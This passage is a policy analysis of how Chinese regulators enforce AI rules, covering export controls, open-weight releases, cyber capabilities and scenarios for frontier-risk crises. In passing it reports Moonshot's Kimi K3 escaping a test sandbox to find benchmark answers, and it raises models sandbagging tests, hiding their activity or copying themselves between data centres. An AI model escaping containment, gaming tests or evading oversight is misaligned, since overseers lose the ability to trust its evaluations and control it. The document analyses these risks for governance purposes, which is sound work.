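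The missing names are another problem. Small companies probably run the unnamed Shanghai services, but officials could also have withheld a name to protect an important company, which the table would then count as small.

The privacy cases allow the fairest comparison because inspectors applied the same rules to apps of every size. Zhipu, Moonshot and StepFun appeared on public lists beside obscure apps and got the same treatment. These cases are a counterexample to the claim that regulators spare leading developers, though being named over data collection does little to slow a company's work on more capable models.

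Large companies sometimes withdraw products, at least temporarily, without any published penalty. Li reports that some major platforms suspended AI agents that role-play as people while the platforms reviewed new compliance requirements. The platforms probably wouldn't have done this if they had expected regulators to ignore violations.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the closest thing to a test of whether Chinese regulators would go easy on the developer of a dangerous model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. Chinese officials almost certainly knew about this, and they are not known to have penalised Moonshot. But there may have been no violation to overlook, because no binding Chinese rule clearly forbids a developer to release a model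 that does such things.

Officials may have spoken to Moonshot privately. The cyberspace authorities hold thousands of regulatory talks a year, and outsiders could not know if one was about a model's safety. They also could not distinguish a developer that changed a model after a private warning from one that acted on its own, so a regulator that had intervened would look lenient.

### The controls that come with favour

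The state limits what its most valued AI companies can do with their people, ownership and technology. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. Officials would probably not give this instruction to an app developer of no strategic interest.

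In 2026 Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, according to a New York Times article summarised in China AI News Digest. The deal would have given an American competitor the agent and the engineers who built it.

In July 2026 officials were discussing limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they might also treat the theft or leak of proprietary model technology as an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for AI start-ups. Beijing may partly have been following the US example, since on 12 June the United States had blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. Trivium China refers to reported talks on export controls between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance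 and Zhipu. Companies in such talks can influence a rule before it is written, and they also learn early what officials want from them.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Companies can export a restricted technology with permission. The public had until 15 November to comment, but the duty to register exports took effect immediately and covered exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

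Under the draft, companies would need permission to deploy a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

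DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account affiliated with state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Six days is very little time for officials to test a model for dangerous abilities, although they may have started earlier. The speed suggests that registration was closer to a formality than a barrier for these two companies.

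### What the export controls protect

Officials and state media mostly describe the draft as a way to keep valuable technology in China. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasises stopping the outflow of core technologies, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentions national security and protecting core technologies. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry also named preventing misuse as an aim.

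The proposed export controls appear to have different purposes. Banning the export of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, protects secrets. The restrictions on the best general models seem meant more to protect national advantage. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets top-ranked models, and a ranking measures how competitive a model is. The most capable models are often also the most dangerous, so these restrictions could improve safety even if that is not their purpose.

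Safety is most plausible as the motive for the cyber items. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the draft cites the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. This is the clearest case so far of a proposed binding Chinese rule aimed at a potentially catastrophic AI capability. But the rule covers exports, so it wouldn't stop a criminal inside China from using the same tools.

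The API exception makes sense if the aim is to keep technology at home while still earning money from foreign customers. It makes less sense as a safety measure, because a hacker abroad can also use a hosted model. The developer can at least monitor the requests and close the account. The exemption for published technology fits neither secrecy nor safety well. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, writing in July before the draft came out, found it unclear whether officials were worried about how AI behaves or about leaks of know-how. The draft suggests that they worry more about leaks, though cyber misuse is also a serious concern.

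### Restraint by Moonshot and Zhipu

Two leading developers limited the cyber risks of their open models in 2026. On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyberattack material before publishing the weights. According to Baptista, Moonshot removed the material from the training text and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

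Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the public still got a model far better at hacking than K3.

Moonshot's standard depends on what other companies have already released. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. At 81%, K3.1 Pro was less capable than a model anyone could already download, while the uncut version would have been more capable. If every developer followed this rule, none would release an open model more capable than the best one already available, but one that ignored it would raise the limit for all the others.

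Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had delayed its own release two months earlier. It introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

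KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the results from Zhipu's model card. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the new model scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for the previous model and slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 but below both American models. Zhipu wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected, although Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

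Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A criminal gang would fall below that threshold, and would probably ignore the licence anyway. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

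The delay may have been more useful to defenders. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that since its previous model, Zhipu had worked with Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu lab and other security teams to search real software for flaws. They found 2,436 in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began submitting them to two national vulnerability databases. Each flaw that software makers fixed before 28 August left one fewer for attackers to find with the public model, though two weeks is a short time to fix so many.

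The vulnerability reports are the only known link between the state and either company's precautions. They told state bodies about the flaws but apparently gave them no say over the release. Published accounts mention no order, test or approval by a regulator in either case.

Indirect influence is quite possible. Moonshot announced its cuts a week after the draft export controls came out, but it must have planned them earlier because it first had to train the model on the filtered data. Discussions of the rules began in the summer, so it could have anticipated them. Zhipu was among the companies that reportedly held talks with the commerce ministry. Both companies also had reasons unconnected with Beijing. K3's escape from the sandbox had embarrassed Moonshot, and in July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer that wants foreign customers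 has to worry about its reputation abroad.

Developers can also drop their voluntary limits as easily as they adopted them. Zhipu could skip the delay for its next model, and Moonshot could decide that hacking ability would attract customers, without breaking any known Chinese rule.

### Policy on open-weight models

China's leadership supports open-weight models but hasn't said which ones would be too dangerous to publish. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech, called for AI to remain under human control and also urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. Moonshot had released its K3 model the day before.

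Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Xi left the tension between openness and control unresolved. The government could stop a company from publishing weights, so officials must not have regarded K3 or its predecessors as an unacceptable risk. This is lenient policy rather than lenient enforcement, because the companies have broken no rule by publishing.

Open models bring China considerable benefits. Free models spread Chinese technology around the world, attract investors and engineers to start-ups, and put pressure on expensive American services. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve every user themselves, but customers can run open models on their own chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models support China's chip industry and carry its technical standards to developing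 countries. It suggests Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance these gains against security risks. One version might leave most models open and restrict only the most dangerous.

Webster doubts that fear of dissent will end the policy. A dissident could run an uncensored model privately, but the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large audience would still have to use closely watched Chinese platforms. A serious cyber incident or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might allow publication but require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals.

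Lawfare contributors predict more confidently that regulators will eventually restrict very capable open models, because people will use them for all sorts of hacking, some of which will embarrass the Party, and the Party dislikes such political risk. Webster and the Lawfare contributors agree that harm could bring restrictions, but they differ on how likely officials are to see enough harm to give up the benefits. The October draft supports Webster's view for now, since it makes open releases easier to license than other exports. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* likewise concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

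Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping models closed or publishing their weights. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models and asked for a share of revenue from outside companies that host them. Webster thinks Alibaba probably kept the Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, since it owns a large cloud service and gains when customers use the model there. A Chinese company's decision to keep a model closed is therefore weak evidence of government pressure.

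Officials may also think they have time. Webster puts the leading Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones, and Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably meet any extraordinary danger first. China could then stop its own companies from releasing equally capable models. This would work for a danger that shows up in a developer's tests, but less well for misuse, because American companies can monitor their closed models and cut off abusers. An ability might therefore cause no serious harm until a Chinese company published a model that had it, and by then nobody could recall the model.

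## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a campaign on frontier risk would need

The platform crackdown stopped Ant's listing and halted Didi's growth, while most companies in the other cases received only warnings or correction orders. The table below compares the five cases on factors that may explain the difference.

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Visibility of the violation | Main targets | Cost to growth | Durability |
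|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qinglang content campaigns (since 2016) | Annual plan; scandals | Content rules, often vague | High: anyone can see a post | Users' accounts and the platforms that host them | Low | Problems return, and so do the campaigns |
| App privacy drives (since 2019) | Annual campaign | Cybersecurity and personal information laws | Medium: inspectors have to test the app | Apps of all sizes | Low to moderate | More than a quarter of named apps failed a re-test |
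| Action against large platforms (2020–2022) | Ma's speech, a Politburo decision, Didi's foreign listing | Existing laws, some long unused, and new draft rules | Mixed: JD.com complained openly about Alibaba, but Didi's data collection was hidden | Three dominant companies | High | Eased after about two years, but stricter antitrust enforcement remained |
| AI misuse campaigns (2025–2026) | Annual plan; possibly scandals | Rules on generative AI, labelling and cybersecurity | High for posts and labels, low for poisoned data | Mostly small AI products and users' accounts | Low | Too early to tell |
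| Leading AI developers (2025–2026) | Inspections | Rules on labelling and privacy, none on dangerous capabilities | High for labels, low for capabilities | Strategically favoured firms | Low so far, but high if officials blocked a model | Too few cases to tell |

Only the platform cases drew a strong response, meaning one that halted a company's growth or cost it billions of yuan. The best predictor of such a response is a challenge to the leadership's authority or priorities. Ant's listing was suspended ten days after Ma's speech, SAMR opened its Alibaba investigation within two weeks of a Politburo decision, and Didi listed in New York despite the CAC's reported advice to wait. None of the other cases had a comparable trigger.

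Visible violations lead to many penalties, but usually light ones. Officials can act against thousands of unlabelled videos because anyone can find them, and a correction order is enough for most. Secrecy delays enforcement more than it reduces the penalty. Didi's passengers couldn't see how much data the company was gathering, and the practice continued for six years, but the CAC punished Didi severely once it had another reason to look.

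A precise legal basis mattered little. The authorities had a suitable law when JD.com complained about Alibaba in 2015, but they waited five years to use it. They published tighter lending rules the day before the exchange stopped Ant's listing. Damage to economic growth didn't prevent the crackdown on platforms either, although it may have shortened the crackdown.

In the Ant and Didi cases, officials could also stop the business at a single point, because Ant needed a stock exchange and Didi needed app stores. They could stop an unreleased AI model in the same way, because one company controls it, but not a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

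These patterns come from a handful of cases that became public because regulators acted. They suggest that Beijing would respond most strongly to an AI danger that both embarrassed or threatened the leadership and could be stopped in one place. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. A wave of AI-made rumours would fit that fear much better than a worrying laboratory test result.

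### Why removal works for posts but not for models

Deleting a harmful post is effective for simple reasons:

1. Someone sees the post and reports it.
2. A moderator compares it with a rule.
3. The platform deletes it, and few people see it afterwards.

Removal also works for apps once an inspector has found the violation, because it stops new installations and the company can correct existing copies with an update.

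The third step does not work once model weights are published. Suppose a harmful post gets 1,000 views a day and the platform deletes it after ten days. About 10,000 people have seen it, but deleting it largely ends the harm. Now suppose 1,000 people a day download a model, and after ten days officials discover that it can plan serious cyberattacks. They can order the hosting site to take it down, but 10,000 copies remain, and anyone who has one can use it indefinitely or post it on another site.

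Safety training offers limited protection at that point. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, warns that people can bypass a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on material of their choice. It recommends that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows they can effectively reduce the risks. A penalty after publication can't make the released model safe, though it may make the developer more careful with its next one.

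Removal would still have some value. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China, which makes it far too large for an ordinary computer. Many users would have to rent hardware, and officials could order Chinese cloud companies not to run the model. That would hinder criminals without much money or skill, but it would do little about foreign users, well-funded groups with their own chips, or smaller models that run on cheap equipment.

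The first step fails when a dangerous model is inside a laboratory, because no outside user can report it. The developer might also miss the danger, especially if the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

An inspection team could visit the company, as joint teams did in the 2022 algorithm drive. But the inspectors might not know which models the company had, so they could test the wrong one. To avoid this, they would need a list of large training runs and records of how staff had used each model between visits, much as smokestack monitors record a factory's emissions between inspections.

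Delay is also much more harmful when the damage is irreversible. If a campaign against fake advertisements starts a month late, more people lose money, but the campaign can still protect everyone else. A campaign on frontier risk that starts a month after someone has used a model to release a pathogen comes too late for the most important chance to prevent harm.

### What a frontier-risk campaign would need

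A campaign against catastrophic risk from frontier AI would need five things. Only the political signal clearly existed at the end of 2026.

| Requirement | State at the end of 2026 | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political signal | Exists | Xi's call to prevent loss of control | An order that makes specific agencies responsible for results |
| Binding duty | Missing | Voluntary commitments and guidance | A legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results |
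| Measurable violation | Partly exists | Test sets and suggested limits | An official threshold for unacceptable danger |
| Inspectors able to test models | Partly exist | State institutes and research laboratories | Regular testing by a body that can act on the results |
| Access before release | Partly exists | Filing for public services | Access to models that companies use only internally |

**A political signal.** *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, quotes Xi's July 2026 call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 had already listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025)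 notes.

This is probably enough to justify a campaign but not to start one. Xi also calls AI a historic opportunity in his speech, so local officials who read it may be unsure whether to crack down. A Qinglang notice removes that kind of doubt by giving them targets and an end date.

**A binding duty.** Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance, agreeing to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 put more weight on misuse in "frontier fields", but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from that round.

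Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined an international agreement in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model they couldn't make safe enough. None of the three had published its promised safety framework by the time Zhang, Kodama and colleagues wrote. Several foreign signatories hadn't either, so the failure shows how little unenforceable promises achieve, not that Chinese companies are unusually careless.

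Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if its model reaches a specified level of danger. For example, a company might promise to keep the weights private if a model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow similar policies, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

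A campaign on frontier risk would need a violation that officials can measure. Chinese regulators already use numerical limits for ordinary AI harms. A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 types of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable service, and sets quantitative thresholds for safety tests. For catastrophic risks, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a voluntary framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable danger in areas such as biology, cyberattack and loss of control. Officials could adopt these lines rather than write their own.

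A refusal threshold that works for content could be far too weak for weapons. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and someone rewords a request 20 times, the chance of getting at least one answer is 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. One answer hardly matters if it's an insult, but one good answer about a pathogen might be all an attacker needs. Tests also have to establish whether an answer would help the attacker, which a list of forbidden words can't do.

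A campaign on frontier risk would need inspectors able to test models, and China has people who can do some of this work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

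A standards group on AI safety brings together several possible inspectors. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT), a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

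But writing standards doesn't give these institutes the power to stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that, in both China and the United States, those who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the specialised capacity to test. The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence pivotal but says it has to overcome substantial domestic challenges.

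A campaign could make the shortage manageable by testing very few models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. If one thorough evaluation took five specialists a month, testing them all would take nearly 5,000 person-months, while testing the ten most capable would take 50. Having so few models to test is a big advantage over content enforcement, provided that developers disclose their most capable models.

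**Access before release.** The CAC sees public services during filing, but not models that companies use only internally. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports. China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside researchers testing open models. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an assessment, and tests of an open model may happen after it is published.

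The commerce ministry could also ask for test results when a company registers an open release under the new export rules, although it isn't known to do so.

The platform cases suggest that some of these five requirements matter more than others. Chinese leaders can punish a company without a precise rule, as they did with Ant, but they can't respond to a danger that nobody has measured or reported to them. The most useful duty would therefore be for developers to test their strongest models before using them widely, keep the records and report bad results.

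### A cyberattack inside China

Suppose a criminal group in China downloads a leading Chinese developer's open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The model finds a flaw in widely used hospital software, and the attack that follows shuts down patient records in three provinces.

In the first hours, the attackers' use of AI would hardly affect the response. The police would open a criminal case, because hacking is a crime whatever the tool. CNCERT would help analyse the attack, while MIIT could direct telecoms companies to block malicious traffic and help distribute a fix. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area after a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. All these bodies would have victims to help and good reasons to act quickly.

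After the police identified the model, the CAC could begin a special action within days. Its 2026 campaign already targeted illegal uses of AI, including cyberattacks. Local offices would look for modified models, attack tools and online lessons, and shops and platforms would delete them. The CAC would soon have large enforcement totals to publish, even if the stolen software and the original model were still circulating.

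China's reaction to the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 supports this prediction. After state bodies and companies began using it widely, central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, but they applied the restrictions to certain users, not to developers. CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

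Officials would show forbearance when deciding how far to hold the developer responsible. They could summon its managers for a regulatory talk, demand stronger safeguards in the next model or delay its next release. They would find it harder to punish the company for publishing the model without a clear rule against it, though determined officials could look for another violation, such as poor data protection.

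The developer could also reasonably argue that its models help protect computers as well as attack them. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese officials who want strong defensive tools would have reason to protect the company that makes them.

The state may also want offensive tools. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reports that China and the United States are both testing frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A ministry that wants such tools could support harsh sentences for criminals while opposing limits on what models can do.

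Officials would probably campaign hard against the attackers and anyone selling similar tools, then require stricter cyber testing for future models. A large penalty for the developer seems much less likely unless it had ignored an official warning. In that case officials could treat its conduct as defiance, which apparently counted heavily against Didi.

### A dangerous test result in an unreleased model

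Suppose a strategically favoured developer tests an unreleased model by asking 40 volunteers with no laboratory training to plan a difficult experiment on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Twenty use the model and 20 use only a search engine. Nine people in the model group produce a workable plan, compared with four in the search group.

The result is worrying but uncertain. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the model's favour about once in 11 such tests. A safety researcher could reasonably want to stop the release, and a product manager could just as reasonably ask for a larger test.

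At this point only the company knows about the result. It might have promised to assess its models, but no known rule requires it to report it. If the company kept quiet, filtered some biology from its training data and released the model a month later, public agencies might not learn what had happened.

If the company or one of its employees did tell the authorities, several bodies could act:

| Body | Power it might use | Main difficulty |
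|---|---|---|
| CAC | Delay the filing of a public service | This doesn't cover purely internal use |
| Ethics committee and outside experts | Withhold approval for further research | The committee belongs to the developer |
| Commerce ministry | Question an open release during export registration | Its controls focus mainly on the loss of technology |
| Ministry of State Security | Treat the model as a national security threat | Officials would have to be convinced that the danger was real |
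| Science and health authorities | Apply the Biosecurity Law | The law regulates pathogens and biotechnology, and it is unclear whether a model counts |

None of these bodies is clearly in charge of the problem. The CAC knows the developer but lacks biologists, while health officials may understand the experiment but know little about the model. Asia Society names eight Chinese bodies with a role in frontier AI, including the CAC, MIIT, the science ministry, both security ministries and the army, and each could wait for another to take responsibility.

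Forbearance could begin inside the company, when managers decide that an uncertain result doesn't need reporting. It could continue in the city government, which may have given the company cheap premises and may count on its growth. In Beijing, officials promoting AI could argue that a rival will release a similar model anyway. At each stage someone could reasonably ask for more evidence, which would let the work continue.

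No scandal would force a decision, because nobody would have died. If senior leaders heard about the result and believed it, they could stop the release in an afternoon. They would have a strong motive, since a pathogen could kill people in China as easily as abroad. The difficulty would be getting a clear warning to them before the company publishes the weights.

The company would probably delay the release and strengthen its safeguards, perhaps after a private talk with officials. Zhipu took similar steps voluntarily when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks over its cyber abilities. Such a delay could work well if the company acted in good faith and its safeguards were strong. But the public would see only a late release, and officials might never check whether staff were still using the original model or whether someone could steal it.

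A binding duty to report would change this laboratory scenario much more than the cyberattack scenario, because the police would learn about the attack on the hospitals anyway. In the laboratory, the manager would no longer decide privately whether to report. The report would also create a record, and an official who ignored it would later have to explain why.

### Whether central authority would be enough

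The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports the views of three specialists, who disagree partly because they consider different stages of a crisis. Lian Jye Su of the technology research company Omdia argues that China's central authority over infrastructure and commercial activity may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could.

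Chinese leaders can give orders to telecoms companies, data centres and banks at the same time, without waiting for a court. App stores removed Didi's main app two days after the CAC opened its review. If a model began copying itself between data centres, cloud companies could cut off the computing power it needed, a response that Zhang, Kodama and colleagues also consider. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a blunter response, in which officials shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible.

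Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither the Chinese nor the US government appears prepared for a real loss-of-control incident. Officials could have the power to switch off a data centre without knowing which one to switch off. A CAC data centre official has acknowledged that China lacks regular professional testing for some of the relevant flaws. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order started a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary.

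Su and Wang could both be right, since China might act faster after identifying a rogue system and both countries might still identify it too late. Their disagreement is over whether the system would still be in places the government controls when officials discovered it. Su's argument is strong for a model confined to a few Chinese data centres, but much weaker if copies are already running abroad or the model has hidden what it is doing. A realistic national drill could show how long officials would need to find the right computers, but neither country is known to have published results from one.

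Local officials could also undermine enforcement, an objection critics have raised to proposals for an international AI treaty. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years and rely on national regulators with considerable independence from politicians. China has no such regulators. Its local officials gain investment and prestige from successful AI companies, so they might soften a test, delay an inspection or pass on incomplete information, and the national government could then fail to carry out a treaty it had signed in good faith.

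Air pollution enforcement is a precedent. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until central inspection teams bypassed them. This supports the critics, since local officials undermined a national policy, but it also partly supports Su, since the central government eventually got around them.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem for frontier AI. China has thousands of polluting factories, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and central officials could supervise those companies directly. Local cooperation would matter much more for finding hidden data centres or smuggled chips. How far local officials could undermine a treaty therefore depends on whether dangerous training still needs a few large, conspicuous facilities. If smaller groups could train dangerous models on ordinary hardware,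 Beijing would have to rely on far more local officials.

China's civil nuclear industry also suggests that full political independence isn't essential, since international inspectors there work with Chinese agencies that belong to the party-state. But the inspectors can count nuclear material, and nobody has an equally dependable way to measure what an AI model can do.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground than people might assume between the Chinese government and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei shares several of the worries in TC260's Framework 3.0. This is compatible with Su's view that Beijing won't accept a pause shaped by American companies. Chinese officials can believe the danger is real and also suspect that an American plan would keep China behind, particularly when Amodei supports limits on China's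 access to chips.

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, is more doubtful about China's stated concerns. According to Axios, Hart thinks the Chinese government used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. It often sent diplomats without technical expertise in AI, and Hart would see it as a sign that Beijing was serious if it sent technical experts instead. Thorbecke proposes direct channels through which companies and researchers in both countries could share safety information. If Chinese developers used such a channel to report dangerous test results, that would be better evidence for Wagner's view than another official statement. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.
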